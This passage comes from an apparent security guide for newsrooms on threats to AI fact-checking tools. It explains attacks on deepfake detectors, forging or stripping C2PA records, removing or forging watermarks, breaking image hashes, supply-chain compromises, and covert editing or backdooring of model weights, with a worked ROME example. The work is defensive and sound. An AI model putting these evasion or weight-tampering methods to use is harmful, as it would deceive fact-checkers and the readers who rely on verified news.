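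The competition entry by Kim and colleagues shows how badly the first approach can go wrong. Their pair of detectors caught 99.4% of the organisers' deepfakes but correctly passed only 43% to 57% of real images. They flagged a file if either detector rated it fake with high confidence, and added a rule to flag it if both rated it even slightly suspicious. In their own trial, the extra rule caught 825 more of 5,000 fakes and wrongly flagged 392 more of 2,000 real images. They later recognised that this looked like a net gain only because the trial contained so many fakes. Among the newsroom's 200 fakes and 800 real files, the rule would catch about 33 more fakes and raise 157 more false alarms.

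An ensemble of detectors also protects less if its members are closely related. Two products built on the same public model may share its weaknesses, and attackers can target a dozen detectors at once. A newsroom should ask suppliers what their detectors are built on, though many will refuse to answer.

That refusal offers some protection. Keeping a model secret prevents white-box attacks, which succeeded almost every time in the 60-detector study, and restricting access limits queries. But attacks developed on other models can still transfer to a secret detector, and if that detector was built from a public model, attackers have a good model to practise on. The 64.5% success rate in that study came from attacks built without the target's backbone or its full set of training images.

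All of these defences protect a score based only on the file. Evidence from outside the file is much harder to attack. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026) cites two online tools that rated the picture at least 99% likely to contain AI-made content. It also identifies the original photograph, published in June 2025, which shows Trump alone. A skilled forger might have lowered both scores by editing the fake, but that would not have changed the original.

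## Forging or removing watermarks, provenance records and image matches

Detectors judge a file by unintended traces. Fact-checkers also use three deliberate signals: a signed provenance record attached to the file, a watermark hidden in it, and a stored fingerprint of an earlier copy. An attacker can try to remove or fake each one.

### How a provenance record works

Most provenance records follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. C2PA (2025) describes how the records, which it markets as Content Credentials, fit together. For a photograph, the process has four steps:

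1. The camera computes a cryptographic hash of the image data, a short code that changes completely if even one pixel changes.
2. It puts the hash in a list of statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the date.
3. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera, and attaches a certificate in which an approved authority vouches for the matching public key.
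4. Later, a checking tool recomputes the hash from the file, tests the signature with the public key, and looks up the authority on C2PA's trust list.

Suppose the signed hash begins with 7f3a. If someone paints a person out of the picture, the edited file's hash will be different, perhaps beginning with c209, and the check will fail. The forger can't put the new hash in the record without breaking the signature, and can't create a new signature in the camera's name without its private key.

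A valid record therefore shows that someone with access to that key signed this file, and that nobody has since changed the parts the hash covers. C2PA says explicitly that a valid record doesn't show that the statements in it are true. For example, a press office can properly sign a photograph of a staged event.

### Getting around the signature

The easiest attack is to delete the provenance record. Screenshots and most uploads to online platforms do this, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

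C2PA's remedy for a stripped provenance record is to keep a copy online, which a tool can find through a watermark in the image or a fingerprint of it. But platforms usually recompress pictures too, so the hash in the recovered record no longer matches the file. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) rate such a result as low confidence, because a deliberate edit could equally have caused the mismatch.

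A forger can also strip the provenance record from an AI image and re-sign it as a camera photograph. This requires a signing key that checking tools trust, which the forger might steal from a device or get by tricking an authority into issuing a certificate in someone else's name. On an ordinary computer, the owner may not need to extract the key, because they control which files the software signs. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device can't provide high-confidence records unless its maker builds in a protected area for signing.

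An attacker can get a provenance record for an AI image without stealing a key by photographing the image on a screen. The record is accurate because the camera did take the picture, but the picture shows a monitor displaying an AI image. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a depth check meant to distinguish a three-dimensional subject from a flat screen. As of December 2026, the system covers only still images, and a depth check can't detect whether people in front of the camera are acting.

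The C2PA standard itself has weaknesses. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that an attacker can replace a record's trusted timestamp without detection, which could make an old photograph look recent. They also changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed the false location. The hash didn't cover the location because C2PA lets parts of a file be left out of the hash so that people can remove private details later.

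Provenance records can also fail without an attack. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Expired certificates can cause such failures, but a trusted timestamp added before the certificate expires can prevent them.

Golaszewski and colleagues say nobody should rely on C2PA for journalism yet. Their advice is sensible because a valid C2PA record is not sufficient proof, but a record can still help a newsroom that already knows the photographer and the camera.

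### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault eight days later. Adam Horshack, a photographer, had used a flaw in one of the shooting modes to make the camera sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate. He later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. The camera signed image data that hadn't come from its own sensor, so he did this without breaking the cryptography.

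Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. In an email reproduced in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon wrote that the credentials on existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This meant that photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their proof of provenance, as did Horshack.

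Revoking the certificates solved only part of the problem. A camera could keep signing images until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service, and verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested a signed AI image after the revocation, Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

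Under C2PA's security guidance, a signature is valid only if its certificate has not been revoked, yet the specification makes checking for revocation optional. This is to protect privacy, since asking an authority about one certificate can reveal which image someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues propose that tools download the whole list of revoked certificates instead, which reveals much less, but C2PA forbids that method.

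The service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). The October changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) don't include a repair or the service's return. Other manufacturers have continued to work on C2PA. In May, Canon (2026) began offering news organisations a C2PA system with its own certificates and trusted timestamps.

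### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive an upload that strips the provenance record. In a simple scheme, the generator has a secret pattern with +1 or −1 for every colour value in the image, and it adds this pattern to the picture. A change of one step out of 255 is invisible. The detector then calculates

score = average of (colour value − image average) × (pattern value)

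In an unmarked image, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so the score is close to 0. In a marked image, each colour value adds an extra 1 × 1 or (−1) × (−1), so the score is close to 1. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with ordinary contrast, chance typically moves the score by about 0.13, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases well.

Many current watermarking schemes use neural networks to add and read the mark, which may encode a message such as an identification number. Others, such as Tree-Ring, put a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts. The pattern affects the broad structure of the picture, and the detector checks for it by running the generation process backwards.

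### Removing the mark to hide AI origin

UnMarker is a program designed to remove many kinds of watermark. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) explains that it uses different methods for different marks. One disrupts the fine detail where some schemes hide their signal. Another uses filters to alter structure and texture, which is how it attacks Tree-Ring watermarks.

Papers differ on how much the UnMarker attack damages images. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) reports that UnMarker greatly reduces watermark detection while keeping visible changes within set limits. *DeMark* (2026), which presents a rival attack, reports that UnMarker noticeably reduces image quality and takes up to five minutes per image.

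Removing a watermark may not require special software. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compared UnMarker, a watermark-removal tool, with general image models on images carrying the Tree-Ring watermark. Without cropping, GPT-4o removed the watermark more effectively, although UnMarker stayed closer to the original picture. When UnMarker also cropped the image by 10%, the detection rate fell to 18%, compared with 56% for GPT-4o. Part of UnMarker's success therefore came from cropping, which anyone can do.

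In other tests, success at removing watermarks depended heavily on the tool. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that one program that regenerates the image removed the mark from 2 of 186 pictures (1.1%), while another removed it from 334 of 500 (66.8%). The study also found that all six removal methods it tested left traces that a detector could learn to recognise. These traces could help investigators, but the detectors were trained on output from the same methods, so they might miss an unfamiliar one.

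Adding a second watermark can also make the first unreadable. Bulychev, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, tested this on 96 combinations of dataset, original mark and attacking mark. They measured bit accuracy, the share of the hidden message that the detector reads correctly. When they first identified the original scheme, adding another mark cut bit accuracy by 25% to 48%. Guessing gets half the bits right, so the larger cuts leave little of the message. A user who passes a picture through several AI tools could unintentionally weaken a mark in the same way.

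A watermark can sometimes be detected even after an attack seems to have removed it. *PGID* (2026) attacked several schemes that embed a watermark in the image generator's starting noise, and the standard detectors missed it in almost every image. An improved way of running the generator backwards restored detection to nearly 100%. A newsroom that keeps the file can test it again when a better detector appears.

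*MarkNull* (2026) reports that Google's SynthID, the most relevant commercial watermark, withstood one removal method but suffered "catastrophic failure" under more advanced ones. This is good evidence that SynthID can be removed, but the test used only 20 images from Imagen 3, an older Google generator, so it is a weak basis for estimating how often removal succeeds.

Google hasn't published SynthID's detection code, so the researchers had to ask its Gemini chatbot whether each image carried the mark. Journalists who do the same get an answer that is hard to check independently, and Full Fact has reported that Google's detector made mistakes on politicians' images. An image without a SynthID mark could also still be AI-generated, because some generators don't add one.

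If a detector is public, an attacker can alter a file and query the detector repeatedly until the mark disappears, or use the answers to work out how to forge it. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several marks or separate keys, before a company releases a public detector. They also describe limiting access to groups such as journalists. But the law may require public access. When they wrote in January 2026, California was due to require AI providers to offer a public detection tool from August. Restricting access also wouldn't stop every attack, because *DeMark* needs no queries and *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) needs only the marked image.

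### Forging a mark to discredit a real file

Forgery adds an AI watermark to genuine material. For audio, *VoxWatermark* (2026) distinguishes removal, which lets a synthetic voice pass a filter, from forgery, which can frame an innocent person. Someone caught on a genuine recording could add a watermark to a copy and cite the detector's result as proof that the recording is fake.

In *PGID*'s tests, standard detectors classified nearly 100% of forged images as watermarked. Newer schemes can resist forgery better. *CSGuard* (2026) ties the watermark to a secret that the forger doesn't have, but forgery still succeeded 28.12% of the time. That is too often for a journalist to treat the watermark alone as proof.

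An attacker can also discredit a real photograph without forging a watermark. Young and colleagues describe someone who gives a genuine photograph to an AI editor and asks for a trivial change, such as removing a speck in the sky. The editor correctly marks the result as AI-modified. A detector that returns only "AI" then makes the whole scene look invented, much as privacy blurring did to the Khanna family photograph. A provenance record showing the original and the edited area would expose the trick, if it were still attached to the image. Otherwise, a fact-checker must find the original photograph.

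### Breaking or forcing an image match

Software often finds earlier copies of an image by comparing perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints that stay similar after small edits. A cryptographic hash doesn't work for this because recompressing the image changes the hash completely.

A simple perceptual hash divides the picture into squares, measures the brightness of each, and writes 1 if the square is brighter than average and 0 if not. Take eight squares:

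| | Brightness of the squares | Average | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 170, 118, 50 | 126 | 11001100 |
| Whole picture brightened by 10 | 210, 190, 70, 50, 200, 180, 128, 60 | 136 | 11001100 |
| Only the seventh square brightened, by 12 | 200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 170, 130, 50 | 127.5 | 11001110 |

Brightening the whole picture leaves the hash unchanged, but a similar change to one well-chosen square flips a digit. The software declares a match when the similarity between two hashes reaches a threshold, so an attacker has to flip enough digits to cross it. Practical hashes are longer, and many use neural networks. An attacker can use optimisation to find the right changes, as with adversarial examples.

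*Double Down on Defense* (2026) distinguishes this evasion attack from a collision, in which two different images match. A looser threshold makes evasion harder but causes more false matches, so the study measured both effects when it tested a defence.

Evasion lets a debunked picture get past a database of known fakes, so staff have to investigate it again. Collisions can be worse, because they can get genuine photographs flagged as fakes. Young and colleagues warn that an attacker can prepare an image before it enters a database so that its hash matches a chosen target. If the image is an obvious fake and the target is a genuine news photograph, the software will flag the genuine photograph once fact-checkers add the fake to their database. An attacker who breaks into the database can also add or delete entries directly.

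Reverse image search has a similar weakness, because it has to recognise altered copies. If a small edit makes the search miss a 2019 photograph of a flood, the picture may seem to show this week's flood. It is unclear how often such edits fool commercial search engines, because their matching methods are private and the hash studies attack known algorithms. In a manual search, a forced match is less dangerous than a missed one, because the fact-checker can see that the two pictures differ, whereas a missed match leaves nothing to compare. Searching for separate parts of the image may help, particularly if the forger has combined several photographs, because whole-image hashes often miss a shared detail.

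### What a journalist may conclude

A negative result for a provenance record means the record is present but fails the check. For watermarks and image matches, it means a working tool searched and found nothing.

| | Positive result | Negative result | Missing signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | If the certificate is trusted and unrevoked, the signed parts of the file haven't changed since signing. The scene may still be staged or photographed from a screen. | Something changed, or the certificate expired or lost its validity. Find the cause before alleging forgery. | No record is attached. No conclusion about whether the file is genuine. |
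| Watermark | A marked AI tool probably generated or edited the file, unless someone forged the mark. The event may still be real. | That particular mark is absent or unreadable. The file may still be AI-made. | No suitable detector is available. No conclusion. |
| Image match | After a person confirms the match, a reliably dated earlier copy proves that the picture doesn't show a later event. | The tool found no copy. The picture may still be old. | The database or search is unavailable. No conclusion. |

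*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines files whose provenance record and watermark contradict each other. For example, a valid record might describe a camera photograph while the watermark points to an AI generator. Fact-checkers should not automatically trust either one, because the record's signer may have made a false statement and the watermark may be forged.

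Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from the three aids. Only 20 gave high confidence, even assuming a secure online service had signed the file. All 20 depended on an exact match with the signed hash, either in the attached record or in a stored copy that the watermark helped to find. A recompressed copy from social media will normally not match, so the fact-checker needs the file the photographer or publisher originally signed.

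## Break-ins, outages and compromised suppliers

An intruder who gets into the computers that support a fact-checking tool can change a stored verdict, copy a confidential draft or shut the tool down without having to fool the model. Most of the methods, such as stealing passwords and tampering with software, also work on companies outside fact-checking.

### What a typical tool depends on

A small newsroom may own little more than its laptops. Other companies, and sometimes volunteers, run almost everything else that its tool needs.

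| Part | Role in the tool | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accounts | Email, shared files and logins | Drafts, sources' names, and password-reset messages for other services |
| Access keys | Secret codes that let the tool call a model or search service | Use of the service at the newsroom's expense, and sometimes its stored data |
| Browser extension | Checks images and pages as a journalist browses | Whatever the extension can read, which may include pages behind a login |
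| Hosting | Runs the software and its database | Stored verdicts, logs and settings, or the power to switch the tool off |
| Model supplier | Runs the language model or detector | The text of each check, and influence over the answers many customers receive |
| Open-source packages | Free code that the tool is built from | Code that runs inside the tool with the tool's own permissions |
| Archives | Keep copies of pages that have changed or disappeared | The power to remove or rewrite evidence |
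| Publishing system | Puts articles on the newsroom's website | False stories under the newsroom's name, and altered old fact-checks |

A small change could do the most damage. Someone with access to the hosting could reverse the stored verdict on the Eiffel Tower claim, or add one website to the list of trusted sources. If the other verdicts stayed the same, a test on ordinary claims wouldn't reveal the change.

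Many newsrooms share suppliers, so a break-in at a supplier like Full Fact could affect dozens of fact-checkers at once. Browser extensions carry a similar risk because browsers usually install updates automatically. In December 2024, attackers tricked an employee of Cyberhaven, a security company, into giving them access to its Chrome extension. They then published a malicious version of the extension, which had about 400,000 users.

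### Attacks on newsrooms and fact-checkers

The easiest attack is distributed denial-of-service (DDoS), which requires no break-in. Many computers send a website so much traffic that it can't respond to real visitors. A DDoS attack hit Mapping Media Freedom, a database of verified attacks on journalists in Europe, on 30 September and 1 October 2026. *MFRR Condemns Cyberattack on Mapping Media Freedom* (Komarova, 2026) reports that the organisation that runs the database restored access by 2 October and found no sign that the attack had exposed personal data. Nobody has established who carried out the attack or why.

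Fact-checkers have faced the same kind of attack. In December 2021, five months before a presidential election in the Philippines, DDoS attacks disrupted the websites of Rappler and Vera Files, which both publish fact-checks, and the broadcaster ABS-CBN. An attack like this keeps fact-checks from reaching readers and any AI system that searches for them.

Stealing email does more lasting harm, because a journalist's inbox can reveal who spoke in confidence, and resetting the password doesn't undo that. *The Washington Post* told its staff in June 2025 that intruders had broken into some journalists' email accounts. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the targets included reporters covering national security and China. The *Post* said it didn't believe the intrusion had affected its other systems.

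A cyberattack in February 2025 delayed print editions across Lee Enterprises, which owns dozens of American newspapers. The company told regulators that the attackers had encrypted important systems and copied files.

On 31 May 2024, the Polish state news agency PAP sent out a false report that Poland would mobilise 200,000 people for military service. PAP withdrew the report, but it appeared again and PAP withdrew it a second time. Polish officials blamed a cyberattack and said Russia was probably behind it. A fact-checking system that scores sources by reputation would have rated the report highly because it came from PAP.

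None of these incidents involved an intruder altering the verdict of an AI fact-checking tool. This is only weak evidence that such tampering is rare, because a newsroom might mistake an altered verdict for one of the model's ordinary errors and never report it.

### When somebody else's service fails

A tool can stop working even if nobody attacks the newsroom. Suppose each check needs six outside services, and each service works 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently, all six work at once about 97% of the time (0.995<sup>6</sup>). The tool is then unavailable for about 11 days a year, although each service is down for less than two days. Real outages are less evenly spread, and an attacker can choose the day, such as the eve of an election.

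These outside services include social networks, where fact-checkers have to look up the posts they are checking. TechRadar's *Bluesky reveals recent outage was caused by major DDoS attack* reports that an attack on 17 August 2026 caused a 24-hour outage at Bluesky. During such an outage, a fact-checker may be unable to confirm that a screenshot shows a real post.

Suppliers of basic software are also targets. In October 2026, a DDoS attack disrupted the main websites of Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, an operating system used on many servers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Canonical Websites Disrupted in Second DDoS Attack This Year* that it was the second such attack of the year and smaller than the first. The immediate effect on a newsroom would probably be small, because servers already running Ubuntu keep working when Canonical's websites are down. But an attack on a company that runs the newsroom's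 model would stop the fact-checking tool at once.

### Damage to stored evidence

Fact-checkers rely heavily on web archives because people delete posts and quietly edit pages after being challenged. The largest is the Internet Archive, an American non-profit whose Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages.

In October 2024, intruders stole data on 31 million Internet Archive user accounts, including email addresses and encrypted passwords. DDoS attacks hit the site in the same period. The Archive took its services offline and restored the Wayback Machine several days later in read-only form, so for some weeks people could look up old copies but couldn't save new ones. Brewster Kahle, the Archive's founder, said the stored collections were safe.

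The break-in therefore doesn't seem to have changed any evidence, but the outage left permanent gaps in the archive. If someone posted a false claim during those weeks and deleted it the next day, the Wayback Machine may have no copy.

Later that month, intruders also got into the Archive's support system with access codes it hadn't replaced. The system held messages from people who had asked the Archive to remove pages, some of whom had attached identity documents. A fact-checker who contacts an archive about a sensitive page leaves a similar record.

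Archive.today, a separate service with an anonymous operator, raises a more serious problem. In February 2026, volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia decided to stop using it and remove hundreds of thousands of links to it. They had found evidence that the service had altered stored pages, including by inserting the name of a blogger who had written about its operator. They also objected that its pages had made visitors' browsers send unwanted traffic to the blogger's site.

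The reported changes affected only a small part of a huge collection, and most of its copies are probably accurate. But neither a reader nor an AI system can tell which ones, since an altered copy looks like any other page and may be dated years before it was altered. Comparing it with a copy from another archive, if one exists, can expose the change.

### Compromised packages

Programmers build most AI tools from hundreds of open-source packages, which download other packages. An attacker who gains control of one package can put malicious code into every tool that installs its next version.

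In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular package that lets software use models from many suppliers. These versions searched the computer for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them out. The package index removed both versions within hours, so only systems that installed one in that time were at risk. The project's maintainers traced the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner they used, which attackers had compromised earlier.

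LiteLLM is an especially useful target because it handles the keys for a tool's model suppliers. An attacker who stole a fact-checking system's keys could run up the newsroom's bills or exhaust its quota. Stolen cloud credentials could be worse, since they might give the attacker access to the database of verdicts.

A malicious package can also change the model itself by rewriting its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that store its knowledge. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe a laboratory test in which a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most AI models. Security software that watches only the main processor misses the change. The researchers have a commercial interest because their company, Stealthium, sells a product that detects such tampering, but the basic method is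 well established.

The method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), comes from research on correcting individual facts in language models. Part of a model works by multiplying a list of numbers that represents a subject by a table of weights. In a much simplified form, ROME replaces the table *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*<sup>T</sup> / (*k*<sup>T</sup>*k*)

where *k* represents the subject and *v* is the output the attacker wants. Take a tiny table with rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), and let (1, 0) represent the Millau Viaduct. The original output is (3, 2), which we can suppose leads the model to the correct height. If (5, 2) leads to a false height, the attacker only has to change the 3 in the table to a 5. The viaduct now produces (5, 2), while an input of (0, 1), representing the Eiffel Tower, still produces (1, 4) as before.

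Real models represent related subjects with overlapping numbers, so an edit to one fact can change others. But a newsroom that tests its model on a few hundred old claims could easily miss a change aimed at one new claim. A system that retrieves good evidence might correct the error, since it doesn't rely only on the model's memory.

### Altering the machine that runs the model

Eclypsium, which sells security for hardware and its built-in software, showed in October 2026 that an attacker can alter a model's weights from below the AI software. It did this work with Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the changes as invisible to traditional security controls.

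*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two demonstrations. In one, researchers remotely altered a model's weights to raise the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says such an attack can take less than a minute and that users would notice nothing.

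The attack needs much more access than a chatbot's users have. In International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), Eclypsium explains that a "sufficiently privileged component" can change the model after the normal checks have finished. This component could be the operating system, a graphics driver, or the firmware (built-in software) of a device that can write to the computer's memory. According to Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026), the easiest target is the host machine that runs the model. An attacker would therefore first have to break into the supplier's servers, or tamper with equipment or software before the supplier installs it.

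Nvidia replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block them. This is compatible with Eclypsium's demonstration, which showed what can happen once an attacker has got past those protections. Two independent hardware experts reportedly endorsed the findings. An attacker with that much control over a server could often change the tool's instructions or stored results instead, which is easier than editing the model's weights. For most newsrooms, though, a stolen password is a far more likely route to a false verdict.

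GPUHammer, an earlier and much cruder attack on weights, changes individual bits in a GPU's memory. Eclypsium says it can cut a model's accuracy from 80% to under 1%. A newsroom would quickly notice a model that was nearly always wrong, so the attack works better as sabotage than as deception.

Digital signatures give only partial protection, as they do for photographs, because a publisher can sign a model that already contains a hidden flaw. The abstract of a November 2026 conference talk from OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, describes such a flaw in a version of a Cisco security model. The researchers added 136 kilobytes of new weights, less than one part in 100,000 of the roughly 16 gigabytes an eight-billion-parameter model takes up in a common format. A signature also can't detect changes made in memory after the software has checked the file.

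### The PHP flaws

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP on their servers, including those built with WordPress, which many news organisations use. In October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that had been in the software for more than ten years. Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that an attacker could make a server run out of memory in a way that corrupts its contents. Under certain conditions, this would let the attacker run their own code without logging in.

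An intruder on a newsroom's server could take control of the publishing system and reverse the verdict of an old fact-check. Other organisations' AI tools might then retrieve the altered version as evidence.

Researchers found several related bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them and the maintainers left them unfixed. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that a team at the security company Calif later used AI to help turn them into working attacks. A newsroom can therefore no longer assume that an old bug is harmless because nobody could exploit it when it was found.

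The maintainers gave large web hosts early access to the fixes, but word leaked on social media on 20 October and forced them to publish the fixes early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes a broken embargo and an emergency scramble, while Whittaker thinks the secrecy largely held and probably prevented many break-ins. Both accounts can be right, because the largest hosts had time to prepare but everyone else had almost none.

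Several BBC programme pages, including those for *Doctor Who* and *The Traitors*, went offline on 21 October. By the next day, nobody had confirmed that the PHP flaws were the cause, according to *PHP2Shell漏洞風暴 BBC多個節目網頁暫時下線* (阿利恩, 2026). Six weeks later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted to these and other flaws that AI had found.

Precautionary shutdowns affected the sources that fact-checkers use. Xinhua reports that 32 British government services were offline on 22 October, mostly so that staff could install the fixes. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes Britain's official economic forecasts, also took its website down temporarily. 阿利恩 adds that the Dutch parliament and the national public health institute were unreachable. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the affected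 sites. That day, an AI tool checking a claim about public spending or a disease outbreak might have found only less reliable pages, with no sign that the best source was missing.

By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Six days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls. Amazon had seen attempts to use the flaws before the public announcement. Installing the fix is not enough for a newsroom that was exposed, because an intruder who got in earlier may still have access.

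Don Smith of the security company Sophos told the BBC that the main difficulty was finding every place where PHP runs, since it can be hidden inside other products. This is hardest for small organisations, because a fact-checking team of ten people may have nobody who knows where PHP is running.

### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance's investigation is useful to newsrooms because it shows how attackers can move from one employee's computer to an organisation's most protected systems, with help from its own AI tool.

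The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a developer tool that hackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the case said the malicious version appeared above the real one in search results because it was in an advertisement. Binance found the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But the hackers had already learned what the engineer's job was and who else was on the team (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

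In September, a second engineer who was looking for a new job received a message from a supposed project director. After several interviews, including a video call with a fake chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the hackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other developers' systems. Nine days later, they ran a malicious script and took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes.

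The thefts continued for nearly four hours. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that suspending withdrawals didn't stop every transfer, and that Binance lost time because it had to create new procedures for revoking the hackers' permissions. A newsroom that has never practised cutting off a stolen account or access key could lose time in the same way.

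AsiaOne's report doesn't explain what the AI tool did, so it's unclear whether the hackers could have managed without it. The same thing could happen in a newsroom, where an intruder who controls one reporter's account might use an AI assistant with access to every desk's files to find confidential material. Filters for hidden instructions wouldn't help much, because the requests would come from an authorized account.

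Fake job offers are also a good way to target journalists, many of whom freelance. A newsroom can't tell its staff not to open files from strangers, because reading such files is part of the job.

### What suppliers can see

A newsroom can expose confidential material without a break-in. If a journalist uploads a leaked document to an outside AI service, the supplier can normally read it, because encryption protects the file in transit but ordinary software has to decrypt it before the model can use it. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, published by Anthropic, states that running a model requires full access to its inputs, outputs and weights. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for most uses of large models.

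How much this matters depends on what data the supplier keeps. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats.

A court can also override a supplier's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. Investigators who want to identify a source might ask the supplier for records instead of the newsroom. Many countries give journalists some legal protection for their sources, but it may not cover records that another company holds, and the newsroom might not learn of the request in time to object.

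One technical remedy is confidential computing, which runs the model in a sealed part of the computer that the hosting company's staff can't normally inspect. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says it should keep administrators from reading the contents of memory. But it doesn't protect against physical attacks or flaws in the AI application, or stop the application from logging what users send, so a newsroom would still have to trust whoever wrote the software.

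Removing a source's name from a leaked document may not protect them. The file's metadata can show who created it, and an organisation that suspects a leak may give each employee a slightly different version so it can trace the copy that gets out. If a journalist pastes even one distinctive sentence into a chatbot that searches the web, that sentence could end up in a search company's logs.

A source's voice is even harder to disguise. A journalist might upload an interview for transcription, or send an anonymous recording to a detector to check whether it is synthetic. If the recording leaks, someone who knows the source may recognise the voice, and software can compare it with public recordings to identify the speaker. An attacker could also clone the voice and make convincing calls to the source's colleagues or the newsroom. Changing the pitch before uploading gives limited protection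 and may spoil the detector's result.

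## Security practice for news organisations

A newsroom can decide which tools to use, what each one may read, and who must approve a verdict before publication, though it can't repair a supplier's model or stop strangers from publishing false pages. Most of this work is organisational, and a small desk can do the most useful parts in a few days.

### What the official guidance leaves out

The most detailed current advice on agents is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance recommends starting with low-risk tasks, giving each agent as little access as possible, and requiring human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI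 Use*, the NCSC's separate, shorter advice is that an agent isn't ready if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain what it does.

The agencies wrote for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and they don't discuss fact-checking. Their most relevant advice is to confirm the critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources, and to have agents check one another's work. Both steps can fail if one attacker wrote all the sources, because a second agent will probably find the same pages.

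*LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, from the software security organisation OWASP, lists retrieval from trusted databases and human fact-checking among its suggested defences against a model's false statements. It gives no advice for fact-checkers whose own retrieval is under attack.

OWASP (2026) has since updated its list of the ten main risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the list ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and misinformation seventh. A fact-checking desk should rank misinformation much higher, since a false verdict is the worst thing it can publish. Prompt injection wouldn't have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few attacks succeed because security teams work hard to prevent them. That may be right, but the number of incidents would be just as low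 if serious attacks had been rare so far.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has only a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses the US government's new term "Super Intelligence" for AI, lists the draft as under review, so newsrooms shouldn't wait for the final version.

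Signatories to the IFCN's Code of Principles for fact-checkers are expected to check the key parts of a claim against more than one source, and to show their sources so that readers can repeat the work. These editorial standards don't cover agents or access keys, so a newsroom has to combine them with security guidance itself.

### List the tools and rank the harms

The first step is to list every tool in a spreadsheet, recording who supplies it, who can log in, what it reads, what it can change and where its data goes. Staff often use personal chatbot accounts and browser extensions without approval, so the list will be more complete if they can report these without being punished.

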